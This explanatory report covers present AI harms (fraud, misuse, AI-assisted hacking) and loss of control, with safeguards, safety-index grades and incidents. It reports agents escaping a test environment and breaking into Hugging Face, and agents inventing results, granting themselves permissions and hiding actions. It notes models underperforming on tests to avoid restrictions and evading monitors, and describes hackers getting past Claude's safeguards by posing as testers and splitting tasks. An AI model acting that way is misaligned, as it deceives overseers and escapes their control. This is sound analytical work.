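# Immediate AI Risks and Loss of Control: Misuse, Misinformation, Disempowerment and the Case for Addressing Both

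## What counts as an immediate AI risk, and what are loss-of-control safeguards?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can write text and computer code, make images and sound, and carry out tasks on a computer. Their risks vary widely in size, and people disagree about which to address first. Some put present harms first, such as fraud and false information, and often add that talk of human extinction draws attention and money away from these harms (the distraction argument). Others put human survival first because extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. A third group holds that both need action now.

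### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control, broadly defined, is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Experts have not agreed on a definition, as Gruetzemacher notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). They differ mainly over how severe the situation must be before the term applies. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for cases where nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

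Gruetzemacher adopts this wording and treats its two cases differently. Where regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for responding. Where it would be impossible, no response plan helps, so the work has to be done beforehand, for instance by designing power grids and computer networks so that people can always shut them off physically. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a three-step scale. It rises from "deviation", which the paper does not count as loss of control, through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control, which is permanent and affects every country.

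Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, without a person approving each one) had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions that "no human directed". The intrusion went on for days, so it fits the broad definition. It does not fit the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI stopped the runs and got its systems back. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, places this incident and two related ones at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control).

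Incident counts need the same care. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, says that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with British government funding, collected over 300 reports for July 2026, nearly twice as many as for June. But the count includes cases where systems lied or ignored instructions, many of which would probably rank only as deviation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still describes current abilities as insufficient for full loss of control, though it notes growing evidence of the relevant abilities.

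Bengio and colleagues use the term active loss of control for a system working against its operators. Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, even though no system has resisted them.

### The safeguards, and where each one stops

Loss-of-control safeguards are measures meant to prevent or contain situations in which people lose control of AI systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires three conditions: a system with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Safeguards differ in which of these conditions they address.

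Developers test models before release for dangerous abilities and a tendency to misbehave. They set a model tasks that would reveal, say, skill at breaking into computers, or put it in a situation where cheating would help it succeed. A bad result can delay a release or lead to extra protections. But testing cannot prove that a danger is absent. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Control can also fail during a test, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards to find out what they could do.

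Limits on access come in two forms. The first restricts who may use a model. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (2026) that, before its public launch in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was open only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government. This allows time for assessment and keeps out unapproved users, but it does nothing about a model running inside its own developer's network. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that the public had never used. The second form restricts what the system can reach, such as the internet, money, passwords or the controls of a power station, and it protects only as well as the barrier holds. Neither form helps much with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer cannot recall it and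 users can remove its safeguards.

Monitoring means watching a system while it runs. Developers may check its actions and its "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Monitoring can catch what testing missed, if somebody notices in time. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Bengio and colleagues warn that training can also weaken monitoring, because penalising a model's suspicious outputs can lead it to produce outputs that the monitor does not detect, while the unwanted behaviour remains.

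The ability to stop a system is the safeguard most people think of first. Gruetzemacher distinguishes automatic circuit breakers, similar to trading halts on a stock exchange, from measures that authorities would deliberately escalate against a system that adapts to them. These measures start with closer monitoring and isolation and extend to shutting down networks or electricity. Circuit breakers suit accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, because the trouble ends once the connection breaks. A halt may not be enough against a system that works to stay running, because dormant copies on other machines could start up again when the restrictions lift. Large shutdowns would also hurt people, including patients on life support, so officials might hesitate to order them.

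Incident reporting comes last, after something has gone wrong. A company tells the authorities or the public what happened, and others can then close the same gap. Reporting can only prevent a failure from happening again, so it is valuable against recoverable failures but nearly useless against irreversible ones. It also depends on what companies choose to disclose. IST found that disclosures about the incidents of summer 2026 varied widely in detail.

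### Misuse, misinformation, disempowerment

Most of the harm AI does today involves no loss of control. Immediate harm is harm that AI systems already cause, or could cause with their current abilities, and three terms cover much of it.

Misuse is when a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to harm others, for example by making sexual images of someone without their consent. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive, so a chatbot that invents a medical fact produces misinformation. When someone does intend to deceive, it is called disinformation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) mentions one example, a fabricated video in which Ukraine's President Zelenskyy appeared to surrender. Disempowerment is when people lose the ability to judge, decide or act for themselves, individually or as a society. It can be undramatic. In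 one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after some months of working with it.

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from wide use of AI across society. Misuse belongs to the first category. Active loss of control is a malfunction, like ordinary unreliability. Most disempowerment is systemic, and so is passive loss of control, which is disempowerment on a large scale. Misinformation falls into all three categories, since propaganda is malicious use, an invented fact is a malfunction, and a general decline in the quality of public information is systemic. The three categories do not cover everything that people mean by AI risk. Bengio and colleagues deliberately left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects out of the report to concentrate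 on risks at the frontier of AI abilities, so the omission does not mean they considered these subjects unimportant.

Whatever its cause, a risk can also be catastrophic or existential, two terms that describe the size of the harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as a million deaths, from which humanity could recover. A pandemic from an engineered virus would be one example. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, for example through AI systems that permanently take power from people. Grey and Segerie likewise use separate scales for cause and size.

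Definitions of "catastrophic" differ widely in scale. Grey and Segerie use the word for events that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. SB 53 is a California law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, its threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, as a bad train crash can, or that does over $1 billion of damage to property.

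### Why "immediate versus long-term" misleads

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as aimed at catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". This contrast mixes how soon a harm could happen with how severe it would be. A biological attack next month would be both immediate and catastrophic.

Prunkl and Whittlestone took this confusion apart in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They went through the definitions that researchers had given of "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues and found four distinctions mixed together:

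- capabilities: does the problem come from present AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- impacts: do the effects fall on society now or far in the future?
- certainty: is the problem well understood or speculative?
- extremity: does one look at effects of every size, or give priority to the very large ones?

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree, and a single author could switch between them, calling some issues near-term because society faces them today and others long-term because they need more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of the confusion this can cause. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon, and the two actually disagreed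 about whether work on the problem was worthwhile today.

The four distinctions also reveal problems that neither camp covers. Present-day AI may have effects that last for generations, for instance if biased decisions entrench inequality or if people gradually stop expecting privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected this combination of current capabilities and long-lasting impacts. They suspected that the camps are divided mainly by a tension between certainty and extremity, since anyone who looks for the largest possible harms usually has to accept more speculation. Moral views matter too. Someone who believes that the worst off come first has a reason to work on present injustice regardless of the forecasts.

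Three cases show how far the distinctions can come apart.

| | Voice-cloning fraud | AI-assisted biological attack | Agent that escapes its operators' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Present systems | Perhaps present systems | Present systems for a limited escape, far more advanced ones for a permanent one |
| Impacts | Now | Possible now, with effects that could last for years | Now for a limited escape, unknown for a permanent one |
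| Certainty | High that it happens, low on the total | Low | High for a limited escape, in dispute for a permanent one |
| Extremity | Small for society in each case, large only in sum | Up to catastrophic or beyond | From a break-in to human extinction |

When most people think of an immediate AI risk, they picture a criminal imitating a relative's voice on the phone and asking for money. This kind of fraud fits the term in every respect, but Bengio and colleagues find little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

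The biological attack is a potential immediate harm by the definition above because it may need no new technology, although people class it as a long-term risk because it is extreme and uncertain. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out after testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to assess how far the practical difficulties of laboratory work still protect the public.

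The escaping agent has moved in the table because certainty depends on the evidence available at a given date. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (February 2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The break-in at Hugging Face came five months later. People still disagree about what it means for the far end of the scale. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, calls the incident a "warning shot". Sceptics reply that people had switched off some of the safeguards and that a company seeking investors gains from making its product sound powerful. The sceptics have a point about the circumstances, but a limited escape did take place, and it would be odd to keep calling that part of the risk long-term.

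### Different failures, different safeguards

Loss-of-control safeguards don't stop a fraudster who uses AI to imitate somebody's daughter, because the system is doing what its user wants. It produces the voice the fraudster asked for and stops when told to. An off switch doesn't help because the victim, the only person with a reason to press it, has no access to it. A monitor that looks for departures from the user's instructions will find none, and a test for whether a model resists shutdown doesn't show whether it can imitate a voice. A filter that refuses suspicious requests, a bank that delays an unusual transfer, or a family that agrees on a password does help against fraud.

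Those measures are in turn weak against an escaping agent. A filter on users' requests can catch only dangers present in the request, but an agent can start from a legitimate task and reach a harmful step that nobody asked for. Checking customers' identities fails for the same reason, since the operator may be who they claim to be and have no bad intentions.

Safeguards against misuse and loss of control partly overlap. IST found three conditions common to the incidents it examined in the summer of 2026: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet. Some of those filters were designed to prevent human misuse, and a filter that blocks a cyberattack may do so whether a criminal or an unsupervised agent is behind it. The safeguards overlap for hacking, which both might attempt, but hardly at all for phone calls that use a cloned voice.

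## Are AI systems being released without these safeguards?

Leading developers rarely release a model without safeguards. They have usually tested it, added filters and published something about both, but outsiders have little means of judging whether this was enough. Protection also depends on where the model runs. With a public product such as ChatGPT, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. When a company uses a model only internally, the public cannot reach it, but staff may run it with fewer restrictions and before anyone outside has tested it. With an open-weight model, the developer gives up nearly all of these controls once it publishes the parameters.

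### What companies promise

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. It usually sets thresholds, such as a model giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, that trigger stronger protections or a halt. The most detailed comparison of these frameworks is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. Of the nine developers it covers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published a framework, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have not.

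The existing frameworks give companies a lot of discretion. Few of the thresholds are numerical, so an outsider cannot tell which test result would oblige the company to act. It is also often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Reviewers found no decision-making authority in xAI's framework and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

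Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic, for instance, replaced its pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. A serious argument for this is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the world may end up with equally dangerous models from less careful developers. But a pledge that depends on competitors fails when competition is fiercest, and if every company waits for the others to stop, none will. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

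### How the companies score

For the index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. It used public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4.0 points, and the institute averaged them. The experts decided how much each indicator should count. The evidence stops at June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the July break-in at Hugging Face or anything the companies promised afterwards.

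| Company | Overall grade (points) | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Published framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | D | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F | No | No |
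| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No | No |

The grades are lowest for existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The top three companies earned their marks there mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers, since the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of them. One reviewer criticised the companies for relying on inspecting what happens inside a model, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

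The institute that gave these grades admits that it cannot verify what companies report, and that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers are prominent researchers who share its concerns. Sceptical reviewers would probably have graded existential safety more generously or left it out. The choice of reviewers matters much less for factual questions, such as whether a framework exists or whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release.

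The companies have said little in reply. When the previous edition appeared in December 2025, Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) in general terms that it would keep improving safety as its models advanced. xAI's reply to the newspaper, apparently automatic, was "Legacy media lies". Mistral made a more substantial objection to the 2026 edition. That objection concerns open-weight models and is discussed below.

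### Public products and their paperwork

AI developers normally release a new model with a system card or model card, a report on the tests they ran and the results. Several launches in 2025 departed from this practice. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card because the company did not consider it a frontier model. A late report can still be good, but until it is published, people are using a model whose test results nobody outside the company can examine.

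AI agents usually lack safety reports. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covers 30 leading agents, only four of which had their own system card. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety test results, and 23 had no third-party testing. The University of Cambridge, which led the research, describes safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging" in *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, but says developers publish plenty about what their agents can do.

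These figures measure what companies disclose, and a company may have tested its agent without publishing the results. An agent that runs on another developer's model also benefits from whatever tests that developer did. But tests of a chatbot answering questions do not cover what can go wrong once the same model can log in to a user's accounts and buy things. This gap is clearest for agents that operate a web browser, which the AI Agent Index places at levels 4 to 5 for autonomy, with little opportunity for the user to step in midway. According to the index, companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

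Outside testing before release is more common for the leading models, though it is seldom fully independent. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI its best marks for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a wide range of external testers. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both pay outside testers, and almost no company has an independent body check its safety evaluations. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. These trials are the most direct way to find out whether a model would help an amateur cause harm. Researchers give some participants access to the model and compare how much closer they get to a harmful goal than participants without it.

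A company may also add safeguards that others consider too weak. Anthropic's Mythos system could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and the company judged it too consequential to release without tight restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. Hiscott and colleagues report that the government was worried about the model's hacking abilities and has since lifted its restrictions.

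### Models used only inside a company

Developers use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and may never release some. Employees use them to write code and run experiments, including work on the next generation of models. Outside testers have traditionally started at the end of this period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the most severe risks. For example, a model with unwanted goals could tamper with its successor's training long before anyone had scheduled a release. Many risks also depend on how the company runs the model, such as whether it monitors every internal use, which a test of the finished model cannot show.

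OpenAI is the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index that disclosed how its external tests relate to internal use. OpenAI said it finished these tests only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute counts this against the whole industry because the other companies have not disclosed this information.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, which shows that internal use can be less protected than a public product. The incident does not show that a released product carried out the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, and OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to the public that month. But GPT-5.6 Sol was running under test conditions, and OpenAI mainly blames the internal model.

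Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed autonomous cyberattacks by their own models. According to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), all of these incidents happened after people had deliberately removed safeguards to test the models' limits. This is evidence against the idea that the same behaviour puts ordinary users at risk today. But developers have good reasons to run such tests, because they learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try, and they will keep testing stronger models this way. When a model's own safeguards are removed, only the barriers around the test are left to prevent an attack, and those barriers failed in July.

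The best evidence on internal use comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and information about how the companies monitored them. METR assessed whether agents based on these models had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing or having allowed it. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

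The report also documents 44 incidents in which, as The Decoder puts it, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents invented results, some gave themselves unauthorised permissions or escaped a closed test environment, and some tried to hide what they had done. As with the Loss of Control Observatory's count, many of these cases would not count as loss of control. Companies run agents on enormous numbers of tasks, so 44 known cases could mean that such behaviour is very rare or that people seldom notice it.

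METR acknowledges how much its access depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of the four could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, and all could remove non-public details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. METR stands by its findings, but these conditions make the report more likely to be too favorable to the companies than too critical.

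### Open-weight models

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and add other safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and user accounts, on their own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained safeguards, and can weaken them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect what customers are doing and refuse, but it can't do this when the model is on someone else's computer.

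A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, so a careful release process matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The four companies without a published safety framework (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) all publish open-weight models.

Mistral rejects this way of judging it. It told Axios that the Safety Index penalises open models, whose business users decide how to adapt them and can add the controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everybody is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on it because anyone can examine them. Mistral is partly right. A hospital or bank may know better than the developer which controls it needs, and independent researchers can study an open model in ways that no hosted product permits. But Mistral's argument doesn't address people who download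 a model in order to remove its controls. Openness also doesn't explain the missing framework, since a company that releases its model's parameters can still publish which dangers it tests for beforehand.

The models also seem to differ in how they behave before anyone tampers with them. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a December 2026 comparison of how leading models act as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models did worst. How easily someone can remove their safeguards is a separate question, and a model that scores well as released would offer little reassurance if a few hours of fine-tuning could remove them.

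### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the development of their models so that safety work could catch up. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports his warning that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He did not propose stopping development altogether, which he thought would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

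The idea was not new. As The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) recounts, Anthropic had made a similar call in June, and in late July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. At about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, asked the US government to help set the pace. The September call came with a plan:

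- Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its employees.
- The US government would, where necessary, exempt companies from competition law so that they could agree on safety standards.
- Democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that companies in China and elsewhere did not speed up while American ones slowed down.

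Altman quickly promised to adopt the first point. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Sceptics could again suggest that the companies were trying to appeal to investors, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market listings. Motives are hard to establish from outside, so it makes more sense to look at what the companies have done since.

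Evaluators were the only part of the plan that a company could introduce on its own, and two companies have started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who use company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings before publication.

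OpenAI followed a month later with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task and the access OpenAI considers necessary for it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.

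NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge, and thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than independent scrutiny. He notes that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its obligations under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, without mentioning Altman's pledge. An evaluator with employee-level access can follow up a worrying remark from an engineer, while one with a fixed task mostly sees what the company has agreed to show.

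Apollo's publication terms are better than its access. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. METR's exercise in the spring let companies drop out unnoticed. That would be difficult now, because the evaluators have announced the work under their own names. Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March 2027.

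## How much harm does deliberate misuse of AI do now?

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI look mainly for models that misbehave on their own, not for people who misuse them. Police and security agencies do record misuse, but they mostly count crimes in which AI played some part, and their records rarely show how much of the harm the same people would have done without AI.

### What AI adds

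Counterfactual uplift is the harm possible with AI minus the harm possible without it. In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a gang of romance scammers can write to 1,000 people a month by hand. If 1% of them lose $2,000 each, the gang steals $20,000. With a chatbot, it reaches 5,000 people. The messages are slightly less convincing, so only 0.8% fall for them, but the gang still steals $80,000 from 40 people. The uplift is $60,000 a month.

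Police would record $80,000 of AI-related fraud, but the uplift is $60,000. If some of those 40 people would otherwise have lost $15,000 of that to a rival gang, the uplift for society as a whole is $45,000.

The result also depends on what "without AI" means. To measure how AI in general affects crime, a government should compare crime today with crime in a world without AI. A developer deciding whether to release a new model should compare it with the tools criminals would otherwise use, including other companies' models. A model can therefore be very useful to criminals but add little harm if an equally good one is already available.

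Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift in much the same way and assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But nobody can observe the same crime both with and without AI, so most statements about uplift are judgments rather than measurements.

### Cyberattacks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computers. It believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed break-ins. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked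 legitimate.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours going through a victim's database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal. This saved a lot of labour, but it doesn't mean that AI caused 80 to 90% of the harm. A state can hire hackers, and this group relied overwhelmingly on standard tools that anyone can download, so it could probably have attacked at least some of the same targets without Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check everything. For instance, it claimed to have login details that didn't work.

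Attackers with fewer people may gain more from AI. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and from there took data belonging to roughly 200 of its business customers. The same attacker then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until it escaped detection, which defenders have long relied on to slow attackers down.

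Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and says that they are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had entered. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

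That rise is weak evidence of growing harm. The researchers included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their score also adds up points for the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score high even if it has no known victims.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which doesn't sell AI models, has made similar observations. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has observed this rise since September 2026 and that it has affected organisations in several sectors. According to the NCSC, AI lets attackers work faster, more persistently and at lower cost, but they are exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could have used without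 it. So far, AI has mainly increased the amount of work attackers can do, and the NCSC does not publish how much more damage they have done as a result.

### Claude Mythos and restricted access

Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos Preview might change this, and announced on April 7, 2026, that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

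Anthropic gave eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair the flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version did so in 6 of 10.

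These results show that the ability is real, but the simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

It is harder to tell whether the restriction prevented attacks. None of the cyber cases that Anthropic disclosed in September involved Mythos or the related Fable models. We would expect this if the restrictions and filters worked, but a model with few, carefully chosen users would produce few cases anyway. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, so the restriction could at most delay attacks. Attackers can also use cheap open-weight models or buy access to hosted ones from illegal resellers, according to the NCSC. In October 2026 Anthropic opened its most capable models, including a newer Mythos, to security professionals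 who qualify for one of three levels of access.

### Fraud

The best official figures on AI-related fraud come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. People filed just over a million complaints in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. Of the complaints, 22,364 (about 2%) mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million (about 4%) of the losses.

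| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (false payment instructions to companies) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
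| Extortion | $122 million | $3 million | 2.4% |
| All complaints, including other types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. Criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once, and they make videos in which celebrities or company heads appear to recommend an investment. Voice cloning accounts for little of the total. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to callers who posed as a relative or friend in trouble.

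The $893 million covers complaints "reporting AI-related information", not cases in which investigators established that AI had deceived anyone. It measures neither the total cost of AI fraud nor the uplift. It probably understates AI's involvement, because victims who never suspected a chatbot won't mention one. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment fraud and more than $8 billion in all investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap could also exist because most of these scams didn't use AI.

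The figure may overstate uplift. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other type of fraud. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. These organisations could already hold many conversations without chatbots, so some people who lost money to a chatbot would otherwise have lost it to a forced labourer.

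The average AI-related complaint involves a loss of about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 for complaints in general, mostly because AI complaints are concentrated in investment fraud, where people lose large sums anyway. Within investment fraud, the average is about $145,000 with AI and $118,500 overall, a difference of 22%. This difference doesn't prove that AI made the scams more profitable, because criminals may use more elaborate methods on richer victims. The figures also don't show a trend, because the FBI did not record AI as a separate category in 2023 or 2024.

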